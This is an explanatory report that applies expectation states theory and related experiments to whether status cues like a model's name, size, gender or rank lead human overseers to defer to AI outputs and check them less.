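# Whether expectations of AI competence sustain themselves and weaken human review

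## How status cues produce deference in groups of people

Expectation states theory is a sociological theory of how people working on a task together come to expect more of some members than of others, and how those expectations determine who speaks, who gets credit and who gives way in a disagreement. Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch developed its best-known branch, status characteristics theory, at Stanford in the 1960s and early 1970s. They wanted to explain why people defer to colleagues with signs of high status, such as rank or education, even when those signs are irrelevant to the task.

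Overseers, the people whose job is to judge, check or approve an AI system's outputs, also see competence cues, which are signs from which they infer an AI's ability before seeing its work. Suppose an overseer receives an answer about a tax rule from a large, famous model, reads it through, thinks it sounds right and approves it. Later the same answer, word for word, arrives from a small model whose maker the overseer has never heard of, and the overseer looks the rule up in the tax code. The overseer treated the two answers differently because of the models' size and name. The provider's reputation or a stated accuracy rate could have the same effect.

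Checking a larger model's answers less closely may be reasonable, since larger models are often more accurate and an overseer with forty answers to review has limited attention. It becomes a problem if the overseer trusts the model's name more than the evidence warrants, or if lighter checking keeps them from seeing the errors that would have changed their mind. Research on groups of people is relevant to both problems and provides a formal model and a standard experiment.

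### From discussion groups to a theory

Around 1950 Robert Bales, a social psychologist at Harvard, observed small discussion groups and recorded who addressed whom. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, report that the members who spoke most also received the most remarks, and that the others tended to rank them highest for ideas, guidance and leadership. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), in its summary of the theory's origins, reports that such a hierarchy forms quickly even among people who start as equals, and then persists.

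When group members differed in status from the start, those with higher status tended to participate more and have more influence. On the ward rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the administrator spoke more than the chief resident, the chief resident more than the other residents, and the most passive resident more than the most aggressive nurse. In juries, sex and occupation predicted who took part and who became foreman. The case closest to this report's subject is that of B-26 bomber crews, in which pilots influenced the crew's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and also when the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has little to do with flying.

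Status also affects how people perceive performance. In *Status in Experimentally Produced Groups*, Sherif, White and Harvey (1955) created two small groups and gave the members an unstructured task. The members' estimates of how well each member had done varied with that member's standing in the group.

Berger, Cohen and Zelditch presented an early version of their explanation in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States* (1965) and the full version in the 1971 report, which became a journal article the next year. Their central term is the performance expectation, an often unconscious anticipation of how good someone's contribution to a task will be compared with another's. People form these expectations from status characteristics, which are attributes whose states are widely believed to differ in worth and competence. A specific characteristic, such as skill at mathematics, bears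 on a narrow range of tasks. People read a diffuse characteristic, such as education, occupation, race or gender, as a sign of ability at most things.

Berger and colleagues claim this only for groups that meet two scope conditions. Members must be task-oriented, meaning they want the right answer and believe there is one. They must also be collectively oriented, meaning they think it both legitimate and necessary to consider each other's opinions. A jury meets both conditions, while a dinner party normally meets neither. The conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a status order may still form in groups that don't meet them, though the theory doesn't predict one.

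The 1971 report builds the argument from four assumptions. The version of 1977, which *Theoretical assumptions of status characteristics theory (Berger et al., 1977)* summarizes, has five:

1. Salience: a characteristic comes into play when members of the group differ on it.
2. Burden of proof: once a difference is salient, members treat it as relevant to the task unless something shows that it is not.
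3. Sequencing: when a new person joins, members add that person's characteristics to the picture they already have, and when someone leaves, the picture keeps what that person brought to it.
4. Aggregation: members combine all the relevant signs into one expectation for each person, and every further sign that points the same way adds less than the one before.
5. Translation into behaviour: a person's standing in the group follows directly from their expectation advantage, the gap between the expectation for them and the expectation for the other person.

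The explanation depends mainly on an assumption about the burden of proof. Berger and colleagues assume that people treat an officer's rank as relevant to a puzzle unless they have a reason not to. They give the example of a professor and a student on a basketball court. Most of us already believe that academic standing has nothing to do with athletic ability, so the professor gets no credit as a player. On an unfamiliar task nobody has such a belief, so people treat rank as relevant by default.

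All the research below shares one weakness. Researchers set people's status and observe their behaviour, but they have to infer the expectations that link the two. *Cracking the Black Box* (Kalkhoff, Melamed and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory as depending on this unobserved link, which is hard to test because the expectations are implicit and often unconscious.

### Two people and one status difference

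The theory includes a method for turning status differences into numbers. Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, illustrate it with a man, p, and a woman, o, who work together on a mathematics assignment. They differ only in gender, and both know of the common belief that men are more competent.

The method uses a graph whose links connect each person to the task's possible outcomes, success and failure. One path has four links and runs from p to the favoured state of gender, then to high general ability, high mathematical ability and success. A second path has five links and runs from p to the favoured state, across to the disfavoured state, then through low general ability and low mathematical ability to failure. Crossing between the states reverses the path's sign, and ending in failure reverses it back, so this path also counts in p's favour, which loosely means that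 p gains a little from the group's doubts about o.

The strength of a path depends on its length i:

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2−i))

This gives f(4) = 0.1358 and f(5) = 0.0542. Each added link cuts the strength to roughly two fifths, so distant associations count for little. The two paths combine as follows:

e_p = 1 − (1 − 0.1358)(1 − 0.0542) ≈ 0.183

The same paths have the opposite sign for o, so e_o ≈ −0.183. Subtracting e_o from e_p gives p an expectation advantage of 0.3653, which matches Bianchi and Walker's figure.

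Further signs count for less because of the multiplication. If p also had more education than o, the advantage would rise to about 0.66 rather than doubling to 0.73. If o had more education instead, the two differences would cancel. Two experiments that Berger and colleagues describe support this kind of averaging. Participants who were high on one ability and low on another fell between those who were high on both and those who were low on both. They took both abilities into account rather than settling on one.

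Direct evidence of skill also produces a larger advantage than a general reputation does, because its paths are shorter. If the group knew that p was good and o was bad at exactly the ability the task required, the paths would have two and three links, and p's advantage would be about 1.50, four times as large as the one that gender produced.

### The standardized experiment

Berger designed a laboratory procedure to test how such an advantage affects behaviour, and sociologists have used versions of it ever since. Partitions keep two participants from seeing each other. The experimenters tell them that the task involves "contrast sensitivity", a fictitious ability supposedly unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. On each trial, participants see a large rectangle made of small black and white ones and must decide which colour covers more of it. The experimenters choose patterns for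 which people pick white about half the time, but tell participants that every pattern has a correct answer.

In each trial, each participant makes a first choice alone, learns the partner's choice, and then makes a final choice. The instructions stress that only the final choice matters and that taking advice is legitimate and necessary. The partner's choices actually come from a machine that the experimenter controls, which is set to disagree with the participant on most trials, commonly about 80%. Participants know only a fact or two about the partner's status.

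The result is a single measure, P(s): the share of disagreements in which a person stays with their own first answer. Lower values mean more deference, that is, more giving up of one's own judgement for another's when the two disagree. A linear equation connects the measure to the graph:

P(s) = m + q(e_p − e_o)

The term m is a person's general tendency to resist influence, whoever the partner is, and q is how strongly expectations shift that tendency. *Expectation States Theory and Research* (Kalkhoff and Thye, 2006) was the first formal meta-analysis of this work and pooled 26 experiments. An update, *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009), lists m and q for 28 experiments. The unweighted averages of those values are about 0.63 for m and 0.10 for q. With these averages and an advantage of 0.3653, p would keep the first answer in about 67 of 100 disagreements and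 o in about 59.

That gap is modest. Both people keep their own view more often than not, and most of what either does in a disagreement is unrelated to the other's status. With an advantage of 1.50, the same equation gives 78 and 48, which is a large gap.

James Moore ran the first experiment on status in this setting, published in 1968, with 85 junior college students. Some believed that their partner came from a nearby high school, and others believed that the partner came from Stanford. Those who thought their partner was less educated than they were changed their answers less often. Moore had also told about half of each group that students from the higher-ranking school consistently did better at the task, but this made no significant difference. Participants who weren't told this treated the school as relevant to about the same degree, as Berger and colleagues' account of the burden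 of proof would predict.

Berger and colleagues then tested 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Each sergeant believed their partner was either a captain, who outranks a sergeant, or an airman third class, who ranks below one. The first group knew only the partner's rank. The second group also learned how the partner had scored on an army classification test, with captains scoring higher than the sergeant and airmen scoring lower. The third group learned all of this and also that people with higher scores did better at contrast sensitivity.

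| What the sergeant knew about the partner | P(s) with an airman | P(s) with a captain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Rank and relative test score | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rank, score, and a stated link between score and task | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Berger and colleagues read the table as support for each of their assumptions separately, but they should have been more cautious about the top row. The sergeants in that row kept their first answer an average of 30.7 times with an airman and 28.7 times with a captain. Given the spread in the data, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so on its own it could be chance. The gaps in the other two rows are too large to be chance.

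The figures in the right-hand column barely change. Sergeants deferred to captains on rank alone, and evidence of ability added nothing. When the partner was an airman, information about ability made sergeants less willing to defer. In interviews afterwards, sergeants expressed doubt that they differed much in ability from younger enlisted men, and the test scores may have removed that doubt. No sergeant had a partner of equal rank, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from respect for captains and how much from disregard for airmen.

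Estimates of q across the 28 experiments range from 0.005 to 0.220. Thye and Kalkhoff trace part of this variation to the apparatus: both m and q are lower when participants work at a computer than in Berger's original setting. In the four computer-based experiments, m averages about 0.53 and q about 0.05. Participants gave way in nearly half of all disagreements, and the partner's status made a difference of only about three percentage points. An overseer also works at a screen, so these four experiments may be the more relevant guide, although the partner in them was presented as a person. Experiments that told participants their partner was a computer are discussed later.

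Thye and Kalkhoff also examined whether excluding participants was related to the results. Experimenters interview participants after the session and exclude those who saw through the deception, or who did not care about the task or their partner's opinion. In the 24 experiments that Thye and Kalkhoff could analyse, the remaining participants resisted influence less when more people had been excluded. One explanation they offer is that the excluded participants were the least open to influence. If so, the published averages describe people who trusted the set-up and took the partnership seriously.

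### How an expectation keeps itself in place

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what happens in a real discussion. Berger and colleagues distinguish four behaviours in such discussions. Members give each other chances to contribute, for instance by asking a question, they make contributions, they evaluate what they hear by agreeing or objecting, and when they disagree, one of them changes their mind. Members from whom the others expect a lot get more questions, speak more often and with more confidence, receive more approval for their suggestions, and yield less often.

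Each step then looks like evidence for the expectation that produced it. On the ward round, the doctors do not ask for the nurse's view, so the nurse says little, and says it tentatively. When the nurse does object, the senior doctor's opinion prevails. A tally of useful contributions that morning would include few from the nurse.

In such a case, the doctors' expectation can appear confirmed for two different reasons. After months of this, the nurse may stop preparing for the round and really have less to offer. The expectation is then self-fulfilling, because it causes the behaviour that makes it true. Alternatively, the nurse may have as much to offer as ever, but the doctors never hear it. The expectation is then self-sustaining, meaning that it persists whether or not it is true, because holding it prevents the doctors from collecting contrary evidence. Asking the nurse some questions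 and checking the answers would be enough to correct a self-sustaining expectation that was false. It would not correct a self-fulfilling one, because the nurse would by then have less to offer.

The standardized experiment cannot distinguish between these, and its designers did not intend it to. The machine gives both partners the same number of chances to contribute, so low expectations cannot depress anyone's performance. The standard procedure also omits ground-truth feedback, meaning that participants are not told the correct answer after a decision, so a sergeant who defers to a captain forty times does not learn whether captains are good at judging rectangles. P(s) therefore measures deference in a setting where nothing can correct it. The claim that deference feeds back into actual performance rests on other evidence, mostly from groups whose members talk to each other.

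A hypothetical case shows how easily an overseer's expectation could sustain itself. Suppose a famous model and an obscure one both get 10 answers in 100 wrong, and in each batch the overseer checks 50 of the obscure model's answers but only 5 of the famous one's. On average, the overseer will find five errors from the obscure model and 0.5 from the famous one. An overseer who remembers the errors but forgets the number of checks will take this as proof that the famous model is better. Dividing errors by checks would eventually give the right rate, but with only five checks per batch it would take a long time, and the overseer would have no pressing reason to start.

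### Double standards for competence

Expectations also affect what people conclude from work they have examined. Martha Foschi, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, extended the theory to this problem. In *Double Standards for Competence*, Foschi (2000) defines a double standard as the use of different requirements for inferring that people have an attribute, depending on who they are. In task groups, lower-status members face the stricter requirement, so a performance good enough to establish a high-status member's competence is not enough to establish a low-status member's.

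Suppose a manager will call a man competent after eight correct answers out of ten, but a woman only after nine. Both get eight. The manager may score both with perfect accuracy and still judge only the man competent. The woman's score was evidence against the manager's lower expectation of her, but that expectation had raised the standard she had to meet. Double standards are therefore a second way for an expectation to sustain itself, and one that more observation would not necessarily correct.

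In experiments published in 1996, Foschi found that the standards for men and women differed more when participants were setting a standard for their partner than when they were setting one for themselves. The standards also differed by sex when participants had little accountability for their assessments, but the difference was not significant when they had more. In *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence*, Foschi, Ndobo and Faure (2019) found that a specific question about competence often restrains the double standard, whereas a broader question, such as whether a candidate is suitable, more readily allows it.

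Double standards are the part of this research tradition closest to the scrutiny of AI outputs. An overseer might attribute a correct answer from an unknown model to luck, and an error by a famous one to a one-off glitch or a badly worded prompt. The results on accountability give some reason for optimism, since overseers often have to answer for what they approve. But they may have to answer for speed as much as for accuracy, and Foschi's participants were accountable for their judgement of a person's ability, which is slightly different from being accountable for approving a mistake.

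Applying a strict standard is also different from checking thoroughly. Foschi's assessors knew how well the person had performed and had to decide what the performance proved. The overseer with the tax question does not yet know whether the answer is right and must first decide whether to find out.

### From a colleague to an AI system

Some parts of the theory apply easily to overseers. Their task has better and worse outcomes, they usually want the better one, and they have opinions about which models are good. A stated accuracy rate on the task at hand corresponds to a specific status characteristic, while a famous name or a large number of parameters is closer to a diffuse one. If the calculations for human partners applied unchanged, a credible accuracy rate would produce several times as much deference as a name alone.

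Whether an AI model's name or size is a status characteristic is less certain. Gender and rank have had centuries to acquire their associations, while the names of famous models change within a few years. But a status characteristic may not need a long history. Bianchi and Walker made up a status distinction in the laboratory, assigned 100 undergraduate women to its high or low state, and had each woman work with a confederate on two different tasks. The distinction affected influence on the first task and again on the second, although the size of the effect depended on which task came first. They also repeat Berger's old suggestion that objects can gain status from the people who use them. For example, a brand of stethoscope can come to look superior because a renowned physician carries one. A model might gain status with overseers in the same way if leading laboratories or law firms use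 it.

The price of an AI model could have a similar effect. In one experiment that Berger and colleagues describe, the experimenters paid participants either 25 or 10 cents a trial based on their scores at an unrelated skill, and explained that they did so only because they had no time to test the relevant one. The unrelated skill then affected who deferred to whom. An overseer who knows that one model costs ten times as much per query as another is in a similar position, except that AI model prices do carry some information about quality.

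Expectations in the theory are always relative, so an overseer judges an AI's competence against their own. A tax lawyer with thirty years' experience and a new clerk may have the same opinion of a famous model but defer to it to different degrees, because they have different opinions of themselves. An experiment that varies only the AI's name leaves participants' opinions of their own competence free to vary.

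Collective orientation is the condition that fits human review of AI least well. Experimenters tell a sergeant in the laboratory that using the partner's advice is legitimate and necessary. Whether a reviewer should regard the system under review that way depends on the job. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI system's suggestion on the screen is plausibly working with the system to find the right answer, and so satisfies the condition. An auditor told to find errors is supposed to form an independent judgement, and might resemble the participants whom experimenters discard for ignoring their partner, so the theory makes no firm prediction here. The roles can also change over time, since an auditor who finds nothing wrong for several days may well start to treat the system as a colleague.

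The other difficulty is that P(s) measures only reliance, which is one of three separate things an overseer can do with an output. Skepticism is suspecting that the output may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. One often occurs without the others. A tired reviewer may approve an answer they doubt without checking it, and a careful reviewer who trusts a model completely may still check its answers because the rules require it. Participants in the standardized experiment had nothing to check the rectangles against, and nobody recorded how suspicious they were on each trial. The overseer in the tax example treats the two models differently in verification, and sixty years of P(s) data do not directly show that status reduces verification. The data make this plausible if we assume that people who expect a good answer see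 less need to check. The word scrutiny here therefore means skepticism and verification together, not reliance.

Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong. Low values of P(s) do not amount to over-reliance because the rectangles task had no usable right answer, so no one could show that a sergeant who deferred to the captain had made a mistake. The bomber crews who followed their pilot to a wrong answer had made an identifiable mistake. To show over-reliance on an AI system, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong and observe whether people follow them.

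The loop of chances to contribute, confidence, evaluation and influence applies only partly to an overseer and an AI model. The overseer chooses which questions to send to which model, evaluates the answers, and decides whether to defer to them. But a nurse on a ward round notices when nobody asks for her view, and may stop preparing. A reviewer's low opinion does not itself discourage a model that has finished training, although the reviewer may write it shorter, less careful prompts and get worse answers as a result. Whether an AI's work responds to people's expectations needs separate evidence. An expectation must affect the AI's work to be self-fulfilling, but it can sustain itself without doing so if the overseer checks a famous model's answers too rarely to find out how often they are wrong.

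## Experiments that gave computer partners a gender or a rank

The Air Force sergeants deferred to fictitious captains whose choices came from a machine, so the label alone produced the extra deference. Later experimenters told participants that their partner was a computer and gave it a gender or a military rank. Overseers seldom identify an AI model by gender or rank. But sociologists have spent decades studying how both affect people, so these experiments are a good test of whether status beliefs about people carry over to machines.

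### How much influence people accept

The theory covers only people who think it legitimate and necessary to consider a partner's opinion. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, found that people can take this attitude towards a computer. The researchers told some of their 56 participants that they and the computer were interdependent, and gave some a shared identity with it. Those who believed they were interdependent were more open to the computer's influence, thought its information was better and conformed to it more. Shared identity alone had none of these effects.

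So an instruction from the experimenter was enough to create something like collective orientation. People may still feel less attached to a team that includes machines. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) asked two American samples, totaling nearly 2,000 people, to imagine joining a team at a new job, and those whose team included a robot identified less with the team. This is consistent with Nass and colleagues' findings, since a person can use a teammate's advice without caring much about the team. But treating a computer as a teammate does not give it high or low status, and Nass and colleagues did not vary the computer's status.

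Malissa Alinor and Ashley Harrell varied the partner's gender in two experiments, which they presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026 as *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* In the first, participants worked on a decision-making task with a human or an AI partner, either male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, as earlier research would predict, but they accepted as much influence from female AI partners as from male AI partners or men. In the second, which compared two types of task, the gender gap again did not extend to AI on either type.

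The human partners make this null result more informative. Without them, a critic could say that the task was insensitive to gender or that gender no longer matters much. Sociologists still debate the second point. *The Most Influential Person in the Room* (2026), presented at the same meeting, asks whether gender still shapes influence now that some evidence suggests people see women and men as equally competent. Alinor and Harrell found that gender does still shape influence, at least in their first experiment.

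Their work is public only as an abstract, without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how large a gap between male and female AI they could have missed. The abstract also leaves out whether the gap for people was significantly larger than the gap for AI. This matters because a gap can be significant in one group but not in another even when the two gaps are about the same size.

The main experiment on rank is Gall and Stanton's (2024) *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*. Its 31 participants played a simple air-traffic game in which they guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate recommended routes. Each participant had a rank of two stars, and the teammates had one, two or three. The teammates were either human-like, with a face and a spoken greeting, or machine-like and silent. All of them made errors at the same rates, with 10% false positives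 and 10% false negatives.

Gall and Stanton found that participants were more likely to accept a recommendation from a one-star teammate than from a three-star one. The odds of acceptance were 1.53 times as high with one star as with three for human-like teammates, and 1.68 times as high for machine-like teammates. The researchers had expected the opposite effect for human-like teammates and no difference for machine-like ones.

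This looks like the opposite of what the sergeants did, but the evidence is weak. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, participants gave the one-star and three-star human-like teammates almost the same score, 3.80 and 3.89 out of 7, so the stars may not have conveyed rank at all. Gall and Stanton urge caution about all their findings on rank. They also analyzed 8,195 responses from only 31 people as if each response were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

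If the reversal is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Gall and Stanton note that their participants scored low on a questionnaire about respect for hierarchy, so the participants may have disliked taking direction from a superior. They also suggest that experience with the teammates replaced first impressions. One participant began by trusting the ranks but "evolved to trust based on the situation". Unlike the sergeants, these participants saw a team score after every mission, which gave them some evidence of how well things were going. Experience with equally accurate teammates would explain why an initial preference for three stars faded, but not why it became a preference for one star.

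### Ratings, prices and blame

A partner's label can affect what people think of it without affecting how far they follow it, or vice versa. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) told participants in an online interview for a mock job that the interviewer was either a human or a computer. The label changed how participants responded to the interviewer but not the impressions they reported. Ratings of an AI partner are therefore a poor measure of its influence.

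In Marek Posard's *Status processes in human-computer interactions* (2014), participants worked on a gender-neutral task with a computer named either James or Julie. The name made no difference to how they rated the computer's performance, but when Posard asked what the machine would cost to buy, they gave James a higher price. A research brief by the Institute for Gender and the Economy puts the gap at 25% and suggests that mentioning money may itself have prompted assumptions about gender.

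Another explanation is that participants based their price estimates partly on what they thought other people would pay. A participant who thought Julie was just as good as James might still have expected buyers to pay less for her. This would fit the theory, in which status beliefs are those that people think are widely shared, but it would not show that the participant personally expected worse work from Julie. Posard gave every participant a computer partner, so the experiment also cannot show whether participants would have rated male and female human partners differently on the same task.

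Ratings of competence did depend on gender in an experiment on AI managers. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) had participants identify a robber from pictures, first alone and then by online chat in teams of three. They told participants that a manager would then pick the team's best player for a £0.50 bonus. They described the manager as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager was fictitious, and the winner was chosen at random.

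Before the game, participants had no strong preference for any type of manager. Differences appeared afterwards, mostly among those who had not won. The table gives the drop in their ratings of the manager's competence, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with participants whom a male human manager had picked. The figures are for participants who thought they had contributed as much as their teammates.

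| Manager who picked someone else | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −2.86 | −2.71 |
| AI of unspecified gender | −2.94 | −2.32 |
| Male AI | −1.23 | −1.45 |
| Female human | −1.93 | −2.81 |
| Human of unspecified gender | −2.18 | −1.00 |
| Male human | −1.60 | −1.67 |

Women rated the female AI 1.6 points lower than the male AI, and men rated it 1.3 points lower. The regressions cover 491 people, with fewer than 30 non-winners of each sex per type of manager. By a rough calculation, each gap is about two standard errors, so the evidence is moderate.

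Women judged an AI of unspecified gender as harshly as a female one, so for them a male label may have helped the AI, rather than a female label harming it. Men's ratings fit a penalty for female managers better, but men were about equally hard on female humans and female AI. Cui and Yasseri told participants that the AI had been trained only on data from groups of its gender, so some may have objected to the training data rather than to the label.

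Every manager had the same record of one decision, which had gone against the participant. Participants drew different conclusions about competence from the same record depending on the manager's gender, much as in Foschi's double standards. Non-winners also said they would be more reluctant to work with a similar manager again after a female AI than after a male one. If people act on that reluctance, a low expectation could sustain itself, because they would never see later decisions that might have changed their minds.

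In Gall and Stanton's study, participants rated after each mission how responsible the AI teammate was for the team's errors. They blamed three-star human-like teammates 0.62 points more than one-star ones on a seven-point scale, and 0.92 points more in hard missions. Rank made no significant difference for machine-like teammates. One participant explained the blame by saying they had "expected more from 3-star agents". Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), whom Gall and Stanton cite, also found that people blamed robot supervisors more than robot subordinates or peers.

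This suggests that high expectations don't always protect an AI's reputation. A visible mistake by a supposedly superior system may count against it more than the same mistake by one with lower status, which would tend to correct an inflated expectation. But the player has to notice the mistake. In the air-traffic game, an aircraft that strayed into the danger zone could be shot down, whereas an overseer who approves a wrong answer about a tax rule may see no sign of the error.

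### Why people might ignore an AI's gender

Alinor and Harrell conclude from their null result that AI "operates outside traditional status hierarchies". The result could also mean that "AI" is itself a high-status label, strong enough to hide any difference gender would otherwise make.

The theory gives different predictions for these two readings. Both calculations assume that half the participants are men and half are women, and both use the average values of m and q from the 28 earlier experiments. The first assumes that an AI has no status, so its standing is the same as the participant's. The second assumes that participants regard the AI as good, and themselves as bad, at exactly the ability the task requires, which gives the AI an expectation advantage of 1.50 before gender is included. The table shows how often the theory predicts participants will keep their own answer when their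 partner disagrees. Lower figures mean that the partner has more influence.

| Partner | If AI has no status | If AI counts as highly skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 61% | 61% |
| Woman | 65% | 65% |
| Male AI | 63% | 48% |
| Female AI | 63% | 50% |

If AI counted as highly skilled, people should follow it much more than they follow men, but Alinor and Harrell found that they followed both equally. Gender should still make some difference, because under the theory, people combine signs rather than discard the weaker one. A male participant who thinks highly of an AI should think somewhat less highly of it when it is female. The predicted gap shrinks from nearly four percentage points to a little over two. If gender made no difference at all, that would be a problem for the theory, although an experiment could easily miss a gap of two points.

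The first reading fits better, but not perfectly. Under it, an AI without status should fall halfway between men and women, but Alinor and Harrell found it level with men. The predicted difference is only two points, so this could well be chance. It could also mean that participants think of all AI as male and ignore a female label. Cui and Yasseri list a 2023 paper by Wong and Kim whose title states that people are more likely to perceive ChatGPT as male than as female. Cui and Yasseri's own results are evidence against this explanation, since women rated the AI of unspecified gender like the female AI, not the male one.

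An experimenter could separate the two main readings by varying both the AI's gender and its stated competence. The experimenter would tell some participants that the AI was excellent at the task and others that it was poor. If a high opinion of AI had been hiding the effect of gender, the gender gap should widen when the AI is supposedly poor. If people do not apply gender to AI, there should be no gap in either case. The experiment would also need human partners of unstated gender, to show how much influence a partner has when their status is unknown.

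Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that measured other outcomes, and it counts against both readings in their general form. In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) asked 578 participants how morally acceptable it was for a human, an AI or a simple computer program to do a task such as diagnosing cancer or screening job applicants. The AI's gender had no effect, but participants found AI more acceptable in a top-ranked organisation than in a low-ranked one. An AI can apparently benefit from a status hierarchy even when its gender does not matter.

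The same experiment fits poorly with the idea that "AI" is a high-status label, because participants found AI less acceptable than a human. Schenk and colleagues describe the status of AI as contested. People credit it with accuracy and objectivity but doubt its reliability and moral abilities. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, found that people think being managed by an algorithm lowers a worker's standing. The label may carry more status on factual questions. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) reports that Paolo Riva and colleagues found that people conformed more to AI than to other people on objective tasks.

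People can apply gender to an AI when they are judging its intentions or deciding how to treat it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. According to LMU Munich's summary of the study, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, participants exploited female AI about as much as they exploited women, and distrusted male AI about as much as they distrusted men. The game has no correct answer for the partners to find together, so it falls outside the theory's scope.

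The burden-of-proof assumption can reconcile most of these results, because it allows people to dismiss a status difference when they have a reason to. Many people presumably believe that a computer's gender has nothing to do with how well it works. If so, they would discount gender when deciding whether to take an AI's advice, yet still let it influence a price or a decision to cooperate. Cui and Yasseri's competence ratings are an exception, perhaps because their story about training data gave participants a reason to think that gender mattered.

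On this account, the null result for gender offers little reassurance about the effects of model names and sizes. A model's provider and parameter count are real facts about how it was built, so overseers have no obvious reason to dismiss them as superficial.

### Perceived status and formal authority

In their October 2026 review of this field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner treat it as established that people respond socially to computers, and that an AI's assigned gender can affect how people evaluate it and whether they cooperate with it. They do not cite Alinor and Harrell's experiments. They also state without qualification that status expectations shape responses to artificial agents, but the only experiment they describe at that point is the one by Nass and colleagues, which was about interdependence. They say only that role labels such as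 "assistant", "adviser" and "manager" may position the same technology differently.

Researchers know little about how trust in an AI develops over long periods, or whether laboratory findings hold across tasks, populations and institutions. Yasseri and colleagues ask researchers to connect the trust people report to what they do, including whether they accept, check or reject an AI's outputs. Checking is the least studied of these responses in the experiments on gender and rank described above, none of which reports how often participants verified an AI's answer against another source.

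Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish perceived status, which is what people expect from an AI because of the category they put it in, from formal authority, which is the decision rights an organisation attaches to its outputs. They give the example of an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendation and a human manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, the recommendation takes effect by default, and employees must justify overriding it. The AI has more influence in the second office, even if it is the same system and employees in both think equally well of it.

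The experiments also differ in whether rank carried any power. Cui and Yasseri's participants could not refuse their managers' decisions, so the ratings measure opinions of a manager they had to accept. Gall and Stanton's three-star teammates had a badge of authority but could not give orders, because participants could reject any recommendation. The sergeants' situation was somewhat different from both. The laboratory rules gave their supposed captain no command over their answers, but they had spent years in an organisation where captains did have command. Some of their deference may have been habitual obedience rather than a belief that captains are better at judging rectangles.

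An overseer's deference to an AI is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a hospital requires physicians to write a paragraph whenever they overrule a diagnostic system, and records show that they rarely overrule it. The physicians may think highly of the system, or they may doubt it but lack the time to write. Replacing a famous provider's name with an obscure one would reduce deference based on high regard, but might not affect deference caused by lack of time. Dropping the paragraph requirement would be a better test of whether lack of time is the cause.

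## The same system under different names and descriptions

Replacing a famous provider's name with an obscure one is most informative when the outputs are identical, because any difference in how people respond must then come from the name. Few researchers have run that test on people, but many have run similar ones. They have described the same system in flattering and unflattering terms, labeled AI-style advice as an expert's, or claimed that an AI was helping when there was none.

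### An AI that did nothing

Medical researchers give some patients a sugar pill to find out how much of a treatment's benefit comes from believing in it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to AI. In the first experiment, participants unscrambled 20 words, with up to 45 seconds for each. The researchers told one group that it would get no help. They told a second group that a system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. Neither system existed, and everyone got the same words in random order.

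The researchers analysed data from 255 people. Those in the second group expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards they still thought they had. Both effects were modest (r = 0.24 before the puzzles and 0.17 after, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). The more impressive-sounding webcam story did not significantly raise expectations. Accuracy was between 67% and 72% in all three groups, with no significant differences.

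In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half used the AI first. They predicted they would solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it (d = 0.32), but they solved about 24 either way. Afterwards they still rated their performance with the AI higher, though the effect was smaller than beforehand (r = 0.45, compared with 0.64).

Participants still held the false belief after 80 puzzles. To discover the mistake, they would have had to count their correct answers under both conditions and compare the totals. The belief lasted because this evidence was hard to notice, not because believing in the AI stopped anyone from counting, so it was not quite a self-sustaining expectation.

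Kosch and colleagues also checked whether the expectation was self-fulfilling. On average it was not, but people who expected more from the AI tended to gain more from it (r = 0.28), which the researchers take as partial support for an effect on performance. However, they did not randomly assign people to have high expectations. Practice might explain the correlation, because people who did the AI puzzles second could have both predicted and achieved higher scores.

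What people already believe about AI may matter more than how a system is described to them. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told 33 people that an AI system had made earlier users worse at a task and more stressed, and told 31 others that it had made them better and less stressed. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and said which of two letters it was. The AI, which did not exist, was supposedly switched on for half of the 400 trials. Participants' predictions beforehand and estimates afterwards averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it (d = 0.53). The researchers found no clear difference between the groups given the two descriptions.

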